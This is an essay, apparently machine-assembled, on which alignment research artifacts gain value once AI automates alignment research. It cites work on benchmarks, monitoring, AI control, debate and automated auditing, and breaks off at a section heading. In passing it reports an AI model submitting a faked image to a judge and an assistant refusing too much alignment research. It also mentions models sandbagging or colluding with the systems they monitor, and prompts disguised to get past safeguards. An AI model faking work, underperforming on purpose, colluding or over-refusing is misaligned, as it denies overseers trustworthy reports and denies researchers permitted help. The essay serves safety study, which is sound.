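# Research artifacts that gain value when AI systems automate alignment research

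## What it means for research to gain value once AI does research

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend and how to tell whether they do. Until recently, people did nearly all of it. AI agents now do some of it, and the companies that build them plan to hand over much more. This changes the value of human research. AI systems may soon redo some of today's work in an afternoon, but they may be able to build on other parts, which would then be worth more than they are now.

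Research artifacts are the kind of work most likely to gain value. These are products of research that others can use without the author's help, such as a problem statement, a benchmark, a dataset or a written argument.

### The plan to automate alignment research

The plan to automate alignment research goes back at least to March 2022, when Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, published *A minimal viable product for alignment*. Leike (2022) argued that people might not be able to find a complete solution to alignment unaided. He suggested the smaller goal of building an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning its more capable successors. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try more things in parallel. Leike also relied on the claim that judging an idea is often easier than having one. A language model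 could produce a hundred or a million alignment ideas, and researchers would look for the best. The field had more promising projects than people to run them, and automation would let a lab turn computing power into alignment progress. The main downside he saw was that a system with these skills might closely resemble one that speeds up AI progress more than it speeds up alignment.

In August 2022, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* made this the company's stated goal. By July 2023 the plan was called Superalignment, and its target was an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, Leike said he expected the wider field of machine learning to automate the design and running of experiments anyway. He saw the remaining job for alignment teams as automating the choices around the experiments, from picking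 a research direction to deciding which script to run next.

In January 2026 Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that the automated alignment researcher was in sight. He had moved to Anthropic, where the company's model Claude was writing almost all of the research code and had passed the alignment team's brainstorming interview. The same year, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reported on automated alignment researchers (AARs), AI agents that propose, run and analyse alignment experiments with little human direction. In a second Anthropic experiment that year, AARs worked on common failures such as deception.

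In 2022, a commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *A minimal viable product for alignment* wrote that AI help was a significant part of their optimism about alignment, but also a major reason their own work might not matter in the long term. The commenter still wanted people to do alignment research in advance, since delegating it to AI could fail in many ways, and rated advance research and delegation as about equally important. But advance research includes very different activities, and an AI system can use the results of some much more easily than others.

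### Four kinds of artifact

- A clearly stated problem is one that somebody has written down well enough for another researcher, human or AI, to start work on it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is an example. The problem is how to train a model so that it answers honestly about what it knows. The report goes through one training strategy after another, with an argument for why each falls short, and singles out a sub-problem that anyone can attack separately.
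- A benchmark is a fixed set of tests with a scoring rule, so that anyone can compare two methods. HarmBench, for instance, scores how often a model complies with harmful requests, including requests that someone has disguised to get past its safeguards.
- A curated dataset is a collection of examples that somebody has selected, cleaned or labelled for a purpose. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described one from his time at OpenAI: people took ChatGPT's answers to coding tasks, deliberately put a bug into each and recorded what the bug was. His team used the result to train a model to point out flaws.
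- A written argument is reasoning that a reader can follow and dispute without asking its author. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* began as a document for staff inside Anthropic. Its author thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned and argues that the problem is open all the same.

Different kinds of artifacts are often released together. For example, Wen and colleagues released a clearly stated problem, weak-to-strong supervision (training a stronger model using only the guidance of a weaker one), with datasets, a testing environment and earlier methods to beat. Much valuable research output falls outside the definition, such as a supervisor's sense of which projects will fail, which is lost when the supervisor leaves.

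### Adding and multiplying

Whether an artifact gains value depends on how human and AI work combine. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel describes two simple possibilities in *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025).

In the additive model, alignment is solved once humans and AI systems together have done a certain amount of research, with AI doing the larger share. If people contribute 10 units of work and AI systems contribute 1,000, the human work adds 1% to what the AI systems did, and it affects the outcome only if the total would otherwise have fallen just short. Gietelink Oldenziel saw this model behind the remark that most of the relevant safety work will happen at "crunch time", when powerful AI is close, and that most work done now is marginal.

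In the multiplicative model, human experts become something like managers of AI graduate students. Progress is limited by how well people can direct the AI systems and judge their work, so better human understanding makes all of the AI labour more productive. Gietelink Oldenziel suggested that what researchers learn today would be worth roughly ten times as much in research output at crunch time, though he offered the number as an illustration and had not measured it.

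The same reasoning applies to an artifact. Let *A* be the amount of AI effort and *q* the share of it that produces something useful, so that useful output is *q* × *A*. Suppose a good problem statement raises *q* from 10% to 12%. Useful output then rises by 0.02 × *A*. With 10 units of AI effort, the gain is 0.2 units, hardly enough to justify writing the statement. With 1,000 units, the same statement adds 20.

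Now suppose the problem statement took 10 units of human work to write, and the same people could have produced 10 useful units by doing research directly. Direct research is worth more if AI effort stays below 500 units. The two options are equal at 500, and the problem statement is worth twice as much at 1,000. So whether an artifact is worth writing depends on how much AI effort is coming and whether the artifact will still be in use by then.

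The calculation can go wrong in other ways. Later AI systems might raise *q* themselves by writing a better problem statement in minutes, in which case the human version adds value only until then. Greater scale also multiplies losses. A misleading benchmark that lowers *q* from 10% to 8% loses 0.2 units today and 20 units at the larger scale. One reader of Gietelink Oldenziel's post similarly commented that language models multiply people's competence, which for some people is negative on a given subject.

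Gietelink Oldenziel attributed the multiplier mainly to researchers' own understanding. Another reader asked him whether safety research today is therefore more about training researchers than about the knowledge they produce, and he replied that both seemed significant. An artifact is an attempt to put some of that understanding into a form that thousands of agents can use at once. How much of it can be transferred this way is an empirical question, and probably differs a lot between a scored task and a philosophical argument.

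Another commenter in the thread challenged the multiplicative model itself, doubting that human expertise on a particular problem would stay the bottleneck for long. The commenter argued that better oversight tools, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning, would let people use stronger AI systems at the same risk of catastrophe, and would help with everybody's problems at once. Gietelink Oldenziel answered that nobody can estimate that risk scientifically, so "the same risk" means little. A further reply listed what to work on before crunch time. One entry closely matches the work of making artifacts, since it covers problems that a few years of grinding could turn from hard to accelerate into easy to accelerate.

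### How people check the results

The useful share of AI effort depends heavily on whether anyone can tell good output from bad. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research on exactly this basis. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), distinguishes three kinds:

1. "Number-go-up" research, where the main question is whether a clear quantitative measure improved. Research on making AI more capable has a lot of this.
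2. Normal science, where people ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, what new predictions it makes and whether the mathematics is right.
3. Conceptual research, where neither experiments nor formal methods can settle much and people have to rely on thinking about it. Philosophy and futurism are his standard cases.

Carlsmith thinks humanity has a good record of evaluating normal science and a much weaker one with conceptual questions. A lot of alignment research looks to him like normal science, so he is fairly optimistic about automating it. For the conceptual part, he hopes automated researchers could do a huge amount of empirical work on evaluation methods, which would then help people judge conceptual research.

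Artifacts suit some of these kinds of research better than others. A benchmark turns part of a field into number-go-up research. A dataset gives researchers doing normal science something to test their hypotheses on. For conceptual questions, the main artifact is the written argument, and if an AI system reads one and writes a reply, somebody must then think about the reply too.

Research can move between the kinds, though, often because of an artifact. Leike listed several areas of alignment where researchers had made progress measurable. Weak-to-strong supervision has a score, and automated auditing, in which one AI system tries to draw bad behaviour out of another and a separate model judges the transcript, gives a rough measure of how aligned a finished model is. For areas without such a measure, he suggested writing a scoring guide, letting AI researchers optimise against it, and revising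 it until it became hard to cheat. Somebody has to invent these measures, which takes a different skill from scoring well on them.

In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes empirical research, conceptual research, and direct alignment work, which makes a particular AI system more aligned, for instance by supplying its training data. He counts working out how to measure alignment as conceptual research. On that view, a benchmark is conceptual work that makes empirical work possible, and a curated dataset can be used directly to train a real system.

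Leike's own distinction applies to single tasks and is a matter of degree. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) adopts it as a range from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks, such as working out what a research paper implies, lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. A fuzzy task can still be easy, since people recognise pictures of buses without trouble even though hardly anyone could specify exactly what makes something a picture of a bus. The worrying tasks are those that are both fuzzy and hard to supervise, because human judgement on them is systematically flawed.

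Bowkis and colleagues think that alignment research contains more fuzzy tasks than capabilities research does. Capabilities researchers can train a model, test it and try again, but alignment researchers cannot safely find out whether a model will misbehave once people rely on it by letting it do so. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Griffin (2026) suggests that this lack of safe feedback from real outcomes may be part of what makes a task fuzzy. Even work that looks crisp involves fuzzy decisions. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, what situations to build and how to interpret an ambiguous response. A well-made benchmark settles many of these choices in advance, for better or worse.

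### Two senses of "legible"

People in this debate want problems to be legible, and they can mean two different things by it.

One meaning is that a problem is clear enough to hand over to AI. Wen and colleagues call such problems "well-specified" and say it would be good to give them to machines, so that researchers have more time for the vaguer and riskier questions that most need human judgement. "Clearly stated" is a better name for this property.

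The other meaning comes from *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) by Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety. Wei Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow an AI system's deployment while the problem looks unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure or sits in a common blind spot, so they may allow deployment anyway.

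A problem can have either property without the other. *Eliciting latent knowledge* gives a researcher plenty to start on, but probably few ministers or chief executives would delay a product over it. Any politician can see why an AI system should not manipulate voters, but that doesn't give a researcher a definition of manipulation or a way to score it. Still, the two properties tend to go together, since Wei Dai expects that problems illegible to leaders will often be illegible to researchers and funders too. He also suggests how one could lead to the other. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* lists many problems he had struggled to get across, and he wrote there that one source of hope might be making them legible to future AI advisors. A careful problem statement would then serve both as a task for an AI researcher and as a briefing for an AI system that leaders consult.

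### The bet

The bet on research artifacts is that AI systems will do a very large amount of alignment research, and that how much of it is useful will depend on the problem statements, benchmarks, datasets and arguments available to them. If both are right, people should spend more of their time now producing these artifacts, even if they solve fewer problems themselves.

There are three objections to this idea. First, later AI systems may do nearly all of the work that matters, including writing problem statements and benchmarks, in which case those written today would matter little. Second, Wei Dai argues that progress on legible problems brings forward the deployment of powerful AI, which leaves less time to work on illegible problems. Third, Bowkis and colleagues warn that automated research on measurable stand-ins for alignment could produce a convincing but wrong assessment that a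 dangerous system is safe.

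## The case for writing down problems, proposals and measures now

Most people who bet that written problems, proposals and measures will gain value expect AI agents to become very good at carrying out research. They see that as a reason to do the writing now, because an agent that can run any experiment still needs somebody to choose the experiment and judge the result.

### Giving AI researchers a direction

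The broadest version of the case comes from Vladimir Nesov, a longtime contributor to the forum LessWrong. Many people in AI safety expect powerful AI within a few years, and some conclude that slow theoretical work is pointless because it can't pay off in time. Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, disagreed. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. At some point AI systems will be able to take over lines of research that people have started.
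2. How well anyone can direct them along a line of research depends on how well people already understand it.
3. So human research changes the mix of directions that are ready to hand over when that point comes, even if the research is hopelessly incomplete.
4. If nobody has worked a direction out, its fate depends more completely on the AI's own judgement.

This argument doesn't depend on powerful AI being far off. Nesov thought it could justify work that would have no hope of practical use for decades if humans did it alone. He had in mind agent foundations, the theory of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions. The argument matters less for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because that work may be useful soon anyway.

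The argument holds only if AI systems are worse than people at choosing research directions. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested something close to this in *TASTE*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for empirical safety research and asked ten safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Pairs of researchers then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher confidently scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 picked that proposal 60% of the time, and none of the other 18 models did significantly better than chance.

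So Nesov's worry about AI judgement was still reasonable in the summer of 2026, but it may not be for long, since Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% with longer reasoning alone. The human advantage is also smaller than 77% suggests. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. One researcher's quick opinion about the best direction is therefore weak guidance for a thousand agents. Confident judgements made after a discussion did better, at 68%, and are probably the ones worth recording.

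Baig and colleagues also found that models gave proposals too much credit for answering the question that had prompted them, although the scoring guide told them not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, but the test covered only 18 pairs. If later systems treat a written agenda the same way, it will strongly influence their work even where it is wrong.

Charbel-Raphaël raised that danger in a 2025 comment on Nesov's post, writing that if current work on agent foundations is flawed, handing it to future AI systems could entrench bad ideas. He guessed that short timelines make long-horizon research about ten times less useful, and this research takes time away from testing existing systems and from governance. He also pointed out that theorists have an obvious motive to believe Nesov.

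The factor of ten is a guess, but the point about lost hours seems right. Nesov's argument shows that unfinished theory keeps some value when AI systems arrive, but not that it is worth more than the other work the same people could do.

### Scoping projects and measuring results

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, made a more practical version of the case the same month. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (Hobbhahn, 2025) starts from the naive plan of building an AI system as good as a top researcher and then asking it to "solve alignment". This plan is flawed because the developer may have no good reason to trust the system, and because the request is far too vague. People who haven't thought hard beforehand about what makes a plan good will also struggle to evaluate a complicated one.

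Written artifacts do little about trust, but they can help with vagueness and evaluation. Once agents make experiments much easier to run, deciding what to run becomes a larger part of the job. Hobbhahn therefore suggested that, in fields where he expected automation to have a strong effect, researchers spend a meaningful share of their time writing proposals instead of carrying them out.

This works best where a team can run many experiments in parallel, and less well where each step depends on the result of the last. Hobbhahn thought monitoring, in which one AI system watches another for misbehaviour, looked promising because much of it consists of small variations, such as changing the monitor's instructions or combining several monitors. Some interpretability work is similar. For example, an agent could try different mathematical functions inside a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks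 a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret more easily. An entirely new approach to interpretability is much harder to hand over. He thought the main preparation for that is to get very clear about how to evaluate such an approach, which people had struggled to do for about five years.

Hobbhahn sets demanding requirements for metrics because reviewers may have thousands of results from automated researchers and little time to understand each one. A metric has to reflect what people care about and stay reliable both when many methods compete to raise it and when an AI system deliberately tries to look better than it is. He therefore wanted people to work out how a model might be cheating. One reader proposed treating a metric like published software, with a public record of every fix and numbered versions so that nobody compares scores from different tests. Its owners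 would keep part of the test private and pay people who find ways to raise the score without improving what it measures.

The earlier calculation assumed that writing a problem statement takes a one-time effort of 10 units. That is too simple for a benchmark that thousands of agents are trying to beat, because it needs a lot of upkeep. Hobbhahn also expected AI systems as capable as top human researchers to overtake almost all of this preparation. He wanted it done so that each generation of AI could help make the next one safer straight away.

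*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) places the main difficulty one step earlier, before anyone can scope a project, when somebody has to turn a vague concern into a precise question. "Deceptive alignment", for instance, refers to a model that behaves well in training while hiding other goals. It is hard to define this precisely enough to write a test and be confident that it measures the right thing. Three of the five research agendas that Africa's team was considering included an explicit statement that the right precise questions had not been found.

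An AI system can suggest twenty definitions, but somebody still has to judge which one captures the concern. In March 2026 Africa expected AI to roughly double the speed of this work, with no larger jump for 18 months. He called the numerical evidence thin and said that a general improvement in reasoning, or a better way to check such definitions, could change things suddenly.

If Africa is right, writing a long list of project ideas is the easier part of the preparation. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of the field, has already published about a hundred example projects across 21 research directions. Fewer people can say exactly what an experiment would have to show to resolve a worry, and Africa wanted funders to shift money to them from people hired to implement experiments.

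### How much better measures might help

In *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, Jan Wehner (2026) tried to quantify the difference between safety and capabilities research by asking in what order AI would make different areas of AI research ten times faster. If capabilities research speeds up first, AI systems could become much more powerful while the methods for controlling them hardly improve.

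Wehner compared five areas of safety research with five of capabilities research. The safety areas were interpretability, alignment theory, scalable oversight (ways to supervise systems that may be more capable than their supervisors), AI control (ways to get safe work out of a system that may be hostile) and tests for dangerous capabilities. The capabilities areas were better pre-training algorithms, post-training methods, data generation, agent scaffolding (the software that lets a model act as an agent) and the efficiency of training and running models.

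Each area received a score from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where 10 means most open to automation. Wehner multiplied each score by a weight, added the results and divided by the total weight of 8.6. The averages for the two groups and each factor's contribution to the gap between them are as follows.

| Factor | Weight | Safety average | Capabilities average | Contribution to the capabilities lead |
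|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.52 | 5.57 | +0.01 |
| Engineering rather than insight | 1.5 | 4.94 | 7.09 | +0.38 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.25 | 6.80 | +0.08 |
| Quality of feedback | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 | +1.18 |
| Limited by labour rather than compute | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 | −1.05 |
| Low risk of sabotage by the AI | 0.4 | 1.20 | 8.60 | +0.34 |
| Commercial incentive to automate | 0.5 | 3.95 | 9.13 | +0.30 |
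| Total | 8.6 | 5.21 | 6.45 | +1.24 |

Capabilities research scores higher than safety research, 6.45 to 5.21, mostly because it gets better feedback. A researcher making training more efficient can quickly see whether a change worked, but someone working on alignment theory often can't, and that area scored 1.38 for feedback, the lowest in the group. Safety research's one large advantage is that a shortage of computing power limits it less, so extra AI labour should help it more.

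In this model, a better measure could raise scalable oversight's total score from 4.76 to about 5.81. Its feedback score is 3.88. If new benchmarks raised that to 7.5, the capabilities average, the gain would be 3.62 points, and each point adds about 0.29 (2.5 ÷ 8.6) to the total. Scalable oversight would then be about level with AI control (5.78) but still behind post-training methods (6.21). If all five safety areas reached 7.5 for feedback, their average total would be 6.39, almost level with capabilities.

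The same arithmetic gives a rough comparison between kinds of artifact. Wehner thinks detailed proposals help by reducing how much new insight an AI system has to supply. If proposals raised scalable oversight's score on that factor from 5.00 to the capabilities average of 7.09, its total would rise by 0.36, about a third of the gain from better measures. Raising its data score from 2.25 to a perfect 10 would add only 0.18, because data has so little weight. On these numbers, people who want to speed up safety research should mostly build measures.

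But all of the numbers are judgements. Wehner spent about a week on the project, skimming papers and reading AI-written reports on the daily work of researchers in each area. The scores have decimal places because he averaged his own with those of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, giving his own somewhat more weight. He also chose the weight of each factor, and warned that the conclusions depend on these choices. Halving the weight on feedback narrows the capabilities lead from 1.24 to 0.76. Doubling the weight on compute nearly removes it, leaving 6.00 against 5.85. A reader also pointed out that the model's assumption that capabilities progress needs little creativity may fail if the next advance is a new kind of system rather than an improvement to language models.

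Adding benchmarks alone may not solve the feedback problem. Tests for dangerous capabilities are already benchmarks, yet they scored 3.62 for feedback in the model, slightly lower than scalable oversight. A test gives a clear number for each AI model, but its designers can't tell from that number whether the test would catch a dangerous one. To raise the feedback score, a new measure would need some evidence that it measures the right thing.

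Wehner recommended several kinds of artifact, including simulated environments for testing AI control and models that researchers deliberately make misaligned in order to study them. He also suggested a benchmark of how well AI systems do safety research, and asked researchers to publish their notes and failed experiments. His favourite proposal was for engineers to build tools that automate safety research today and fix whatever breaks. He acknowledged a significant risk that such tools would also speed up capabilities research. Benchmarks for safety research could have a similar effect if they also reward general research skill.

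### Turning a hard problem into an easier one

The commenter on *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* who suggested working on problems that effort could make easier to accelerate gave the theoretical work at ARC, the Alignment Research Center, as an example. The commenter also listed problems that people must solve before they can safely speed up research with AI, such as how to supervise it, and problems that AI will not speed up much, such as policy and very conceptual questions. ARC turned out to be a good example. In June 2026 it announced a public contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, and explained that it now looked possible to make progress on some of its core problems by hill-climbing, which means trying many methods and keeping those that raise a score.

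The contest starts from the difficulty of testing whether a powerful AI system could ever undermine human control in some unusual situation. Testers could run the system on a huge number of inputs, but a clever system might recognise the tests. ARC wants to answer such questions by working from the system's internals, and it began with much simpler networks. Each contest network takes a list of *n* numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by a table of random weights and replaces negative results with zero. Contestants have to estimate the network's average output, E[*M*(*X*)], where *M*(*X*) is the output for a random input *X* drawn from a normal distribution. They aim for as little squared error as possible on a fixed computing budget.

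The obvious method is to run the network on many random inputs and average the results. ARC hopes to beat it with "mechanistic" methods, which work out the answer from the weights. A summary of the talk *Low probability estimation*, published by the safety organisation FAR.AI, describes the underlying conjecture that an algorithm using the network's structure should be able to estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well. An entry that beats sampling without using sampling is therefore some evidence for the conjecture. Finding a score that could provide such evidence took years of conceptual work, so ARC could not have started with the contest.

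Contestants could use language models as much as they liked, and many people entered. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey posted on the contest forum, one entrant scanned 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own, nearly all of them undocumented. The prizes for high scores gave people a reason not to share their methods.

ARC had foreseen part of this problem. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) offered separate prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 for the methods that most improved understanding. ARC was less interested in finely tuned constants or opaque code optimised by a language model, and its staff would judge the entries themselves, mainly from written explanations. One contestant, in *Phase 1 Report, Submission 327801*, suspected that the scoring had put people off mechanistic methods and suggested making sampling too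 computationally demanding to use. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) also tightened the rules, banning computation outside the official system for counting operations and warning that code allowed in the first phase could now lead to disqualification.

So ARC made part of its agenda easy to work on. People who understand the theory still have to decide which entries contain a useful idea. The score lets the staff begin with the entries that did best, but the need for expert review limits how many agents ARC could usefully employ.

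Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, gave a further reason to do such work in advance. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), he put the chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before broadly superhuman AI at 20–30%. If they do, he expects people to have months or years to find another approach, amid great confusion. Human attention would be scarce, and AI systems' conceptual research might still be "slop" that looks good only in the short term. He thinks that would make it difficult to start ambitious projects that nobody had already systematised. He thinks AI help would be valuable in that period, but not valuable enough to make preparation irrelevant.

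Christiano was also recruiting for ARC when he wrote this, which is a reason for some caution. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

### Who will direct the AI researchers

A written agenda is useful only if someone carries it out. In the comments on Nesov's post, Nikola Jurkovic argued that AI agents will pursue a direction only if the leaders of an AI company choose it or defer to agents that choose it. He concluded that researchers should now put much of their effort into building credibility and a widely accepted account of how their work would help. Otherwise, he argued, the agents will probably never take up that work, though he allowed that they might see the value of an unpopular direction and persuade the leadership to fund it.

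John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that company leaders would matter much less than this. He argued that no company had kept a large lead for long, and that as long as one of the leading companies kept selling access, outside researchers could direct models nearly as good as the best. He thought they should learn to use AI systems well as researchers and worry less about convincing executives.

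Lucas Teixeira objected that access to a model doesn't guarantee access to computing power. Once AI systems can automate research, companies may keep more of their compute for their own projects. Outside work would continue, but too slowly to matter if capabilities were advancing much faster inside the companies. Wentworth doubted that every company would stop serving customers, since building models and using them are different businesses. He also doubted that compute would be the limiting factor in alignment research.

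Thane Ruthenis thought AI companies might stop selling their best models if these became too useful for cyberattacks, or if using them to run businesses in-house became more profitable than selling them. Or they might sell only to large, vetted customers. If progress accelerated, a model 90 days behind the best could be as far behind as GPT-2 was behind GPT-4.

Events in 2026 partly supported Wentworth's view on access. *TASTE* compared 19 models from eight developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and three Chinese companies, so researchers had a wide choice. ARC could invite anyone to use a language model on its problem. But neither fact shows how far the models on sale trailed the ones companies used internally, which was Ruthenis's concern. ARC didn't take access for granted, since the job Christiano advertised to lead its automation work included securing models and compute. Even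 a model that is on sale may be hard to use for alignment research. Africa reported evidence from inside AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, that Claude refused too much of it.

Whether compute matters depends partly on how the problem is set up. In the first phase of ARC's contest, each entry had 60 seconds of running time per network, so contestants could test ideas with little compute. This is a good reason to design problems that way if outsiders are meant to work on them. Training a large model to be honest can't be scaled down like this, and Hobbhahn warned that such safety methods may stall because they need training compute just when everyone else in the company wants it. The 12 points that Fable 5 gained from longer reasoning also suggest that two teams with the same model can get different results if one can afford to run it for longer.

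Jurkovic's condition therefore applies most strongly to expensive work on the newest models. Anthropic's two experiments with automated alignment researchers match his view, since the company supplied the agents and compute and chose the problems. For cheaper problems, Wentworth's answer is probably good enough, as long as an outsider wants to do the work.

Wehner suggested that companies give safety researchers a month with each new model before applying it to capabilities research, and that they promise a fixed share of their compute to automated safety work. He didn't say how large the share should be.

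## The case for leaving this work to later AI systems

The expectation that AI agents will become very good at research can also be a reason to delay this work. If next year's model can produce a better benchmark in an afternoon, months spent on one today will achieve very little.

### Why artifacts might lose value

Erik Jenner, an AI safety researcher, worried that it might make sense to delay his own work on interpretability and mechanistic anomaly detection until AI could speed it up. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to notice when a model produces an answer for an unusual internal reason. He thought AI could probably take over much of his work, at least in part, and found it plausible that people wouldn't strictly need the work to use the first very capable AI systems safely.

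Jenner thought researchers could better spend the time developing less speculative ways of using those early systems safely, or doing work that is hard to hand over to AI but makes other work easier to hand over. His example was deciding what counts as a good explanation of a model's internals. Once people have a definition, AI systems can search for explanations that meet it. Such a definition is a research artifact, so his argument counts only against artifacts that AI could soon make unaided.

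He held this view tentatively because he didn't trust his own forecasts of what AI would automate early, and because it is hard to develop a research agenda without running some experiments. Another researcher applied the same idea to scheduling. If a large engineering-heavy project would take seven months today, it may be better to write a proposal for it, spend six months on ten small projects, and then have AI agents finish the large one in two months. The proposal is still worth writing under this plan, although carrying out the project now is less valuable.

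Charbel-Raphaël went further in his reply to Nesov, applying his tenfold discount to the written theory too. He accepted that a half-finished paper on decision theory would probably help a future AI researcher more than nothing. But he suggested giving future systems less but better guidance, perhaps about research methods and ways to verify results.

In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, even Hobbhahn, who wants the preparation done, expects almost all of it to be "bitter-lessoned" by later AI systems. The word refers to computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods with more computing power tend to overtake methods with human knowledge built in.

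### What a head start is worth

In the earlier example, a good problem statement added 20 units of useful output when AI agents put in 1,000 units of effort. Suppose they put in that much effort every month. If an AI system can write an equally good statement after three months, the human-written one adds 3 × 20 = 60 units. It would add the same 60 units whether it could have guided research for ten years or would have gone out of date in the fourth month.

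In general, the value is *v* × (*t*<sub>make</sub> − *t*<sub>use</sub>), where *v* is the monthly gain, *t*<sub>use</sub> is when agents can start using the artifact, and *t*<sub>make</sub> is when AI can produce an equivalent. If people had used the statement for 30 months, it would have added 600 units. Replacing it after three months cuts that by a factor of ten, which happens to match Charbel-Raphaël's guess.

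But 60 units may still be worthwhile. The same people could have produced 10 units by doing research directly, and the statement makes up for those in two weeks. This depends on a lot of AI effort being available before AI can write the statement. With only 10 units of AI effort a month, the statement would add 0.2 units a month and take more than four years to make up for the lost research. If the first system that can supply 1,000 units can also write the statement, the human version adds nothing, and human work matters as little as it does in the additive model.

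Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave a reason to expect a longer gap. On what he called quite optimistic assumptions, AI might make research three times as fast for one year and ten times as fast for another. Those two years would produce 13 years' worth of work. But he thought integration delays, safety precautions and the difficulty of speeding up safety work might remove half the benefit, leaving about six additional years' worth.

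In the example, if a lab needed three extra months to bring the AI-written statement into use, the value of the human-written one would rise to 120 units. The same delays could also hold up the human-written statement, and then its value would not change. Delays raise the value of a human-made artifact only if people have already connected it to the tools that agents use. Hobbhahn recommended this kind of preparation, with safety procedures that a developer can plug a new model into on the day it arrives. For monitoring, the developer would need tests ready to check whether the new model is deliberately underperforming and whether it would collude with the system it monitors.

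The calculation also leaves out what happens after the three months. Hobbhahn thought a period of between three months and three years might largely determine how AI turns out for humanity. A benchmark that AI replaces after three months may have helped developers find a fault in the system that replaced it. So a short life is not a strong objection if the artifact is in use at the right time, but the objection is much stronger if AI systems can already make the artifact themselves.

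### Evaluations that AI systems write

AI systems have written some kinds of tests for years. In 2022, Anthropic's *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* described 154 datasets of short questions, written by language models, about how models tend to behave. Paid raters agreed with 90–100% of the labels. Hobbhahn wrote in 2025 that using language models had become the normal way to produce simple question-and-answer tests.

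In Hobbhahn's sketch of how the rest of the job might follow, AI systems would first build complex simulated environments instead of short questions. Researchers would then give them more human expertise, for instance by training them on existing tests. Later, agents would build and improve tests around the clock from a general description, while people still decided which threats to test for. In the last step, the agents would choose the threats too. Hobbhahn thought specialised systems might maintain millions of good tests at least one generation of AI before any system could automate AI research as a whole. If so, tests of model behaviour will be among the first artifacts to lose their value.

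Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, already does much of this. It works roughly as follows:

1. A person writes a short instruction in plain language, such as to find out whether a model will hide a mistake from its user.
2. An AI auditor invents a situation to fit, then plays the user in conversation with the model. If the model tries to use a tool, such as an email account, the auditor makes up the result.
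3. The auditor adapts its approach to the model's answers, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else.
4. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it for traits such as deception.
5. People read the transcripts that received the most worrying scores.

Building one such test by hand could take a researcher days, but with Petri the researcher only has to write a few sentences. Somebody must still think of the behaviour to look for, which is a serious limit because nobody has benchmarks for failures they haven't imagined.

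The judge can also be a weak point. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a test on freelance-style work in which GPT-5.5 submitted a faked image of a 3D design. A judge could catch the fake only by opening the project file and inspecting the shapes, so an AI judge that can't reliably use the software would miss it. AI judges therefore share the limits of the AI workers they grade. This is probably less of a problem for Petri when all the evidence is in the transcript, as when a lie contradicts an earlier message. It is harder to judge whether a model has sabotaged a long piece of code.

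### Why tests for debate are harder

Debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a less capable judge, in the hope that the honest one can expose the other's mistakes. According to Africa, Google DeepMind's work on debate went slowly despite a strong team and access to automation. The team needed benchmarks and datasets to improve its methods, and ran into unforeseen problems, such as juries of AI judges whose judgements were too similar.

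UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of the institute's research agenda, lists one of the missing datasets, a set of questions on which a dishonest debater could win with an "obfuscated argument". Such an argument has so many steps that the honest debater cannot efficiently point out the mistake, even if both sides know there must be one.

This dataset is hard to make because its author has to know the right answer to each question, while the honest debater must be unable to show efficiently where the false argument goes wrong. An AI system can easily write long bad arguments, but length alone doesn't make an argument hard to refute. UK AISI also suggests an easier substitute, in which researchers hide some of an agent's actions from the judge. The researchers know what happened, so they can measure how often the judge is wrong. AI could probably build many such environments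 once somebody has had the idea, but people would still have to check that a judge who lacks information is a fair stand-in for one who can't follow the argument.

### Choosing experiments and choosing questions

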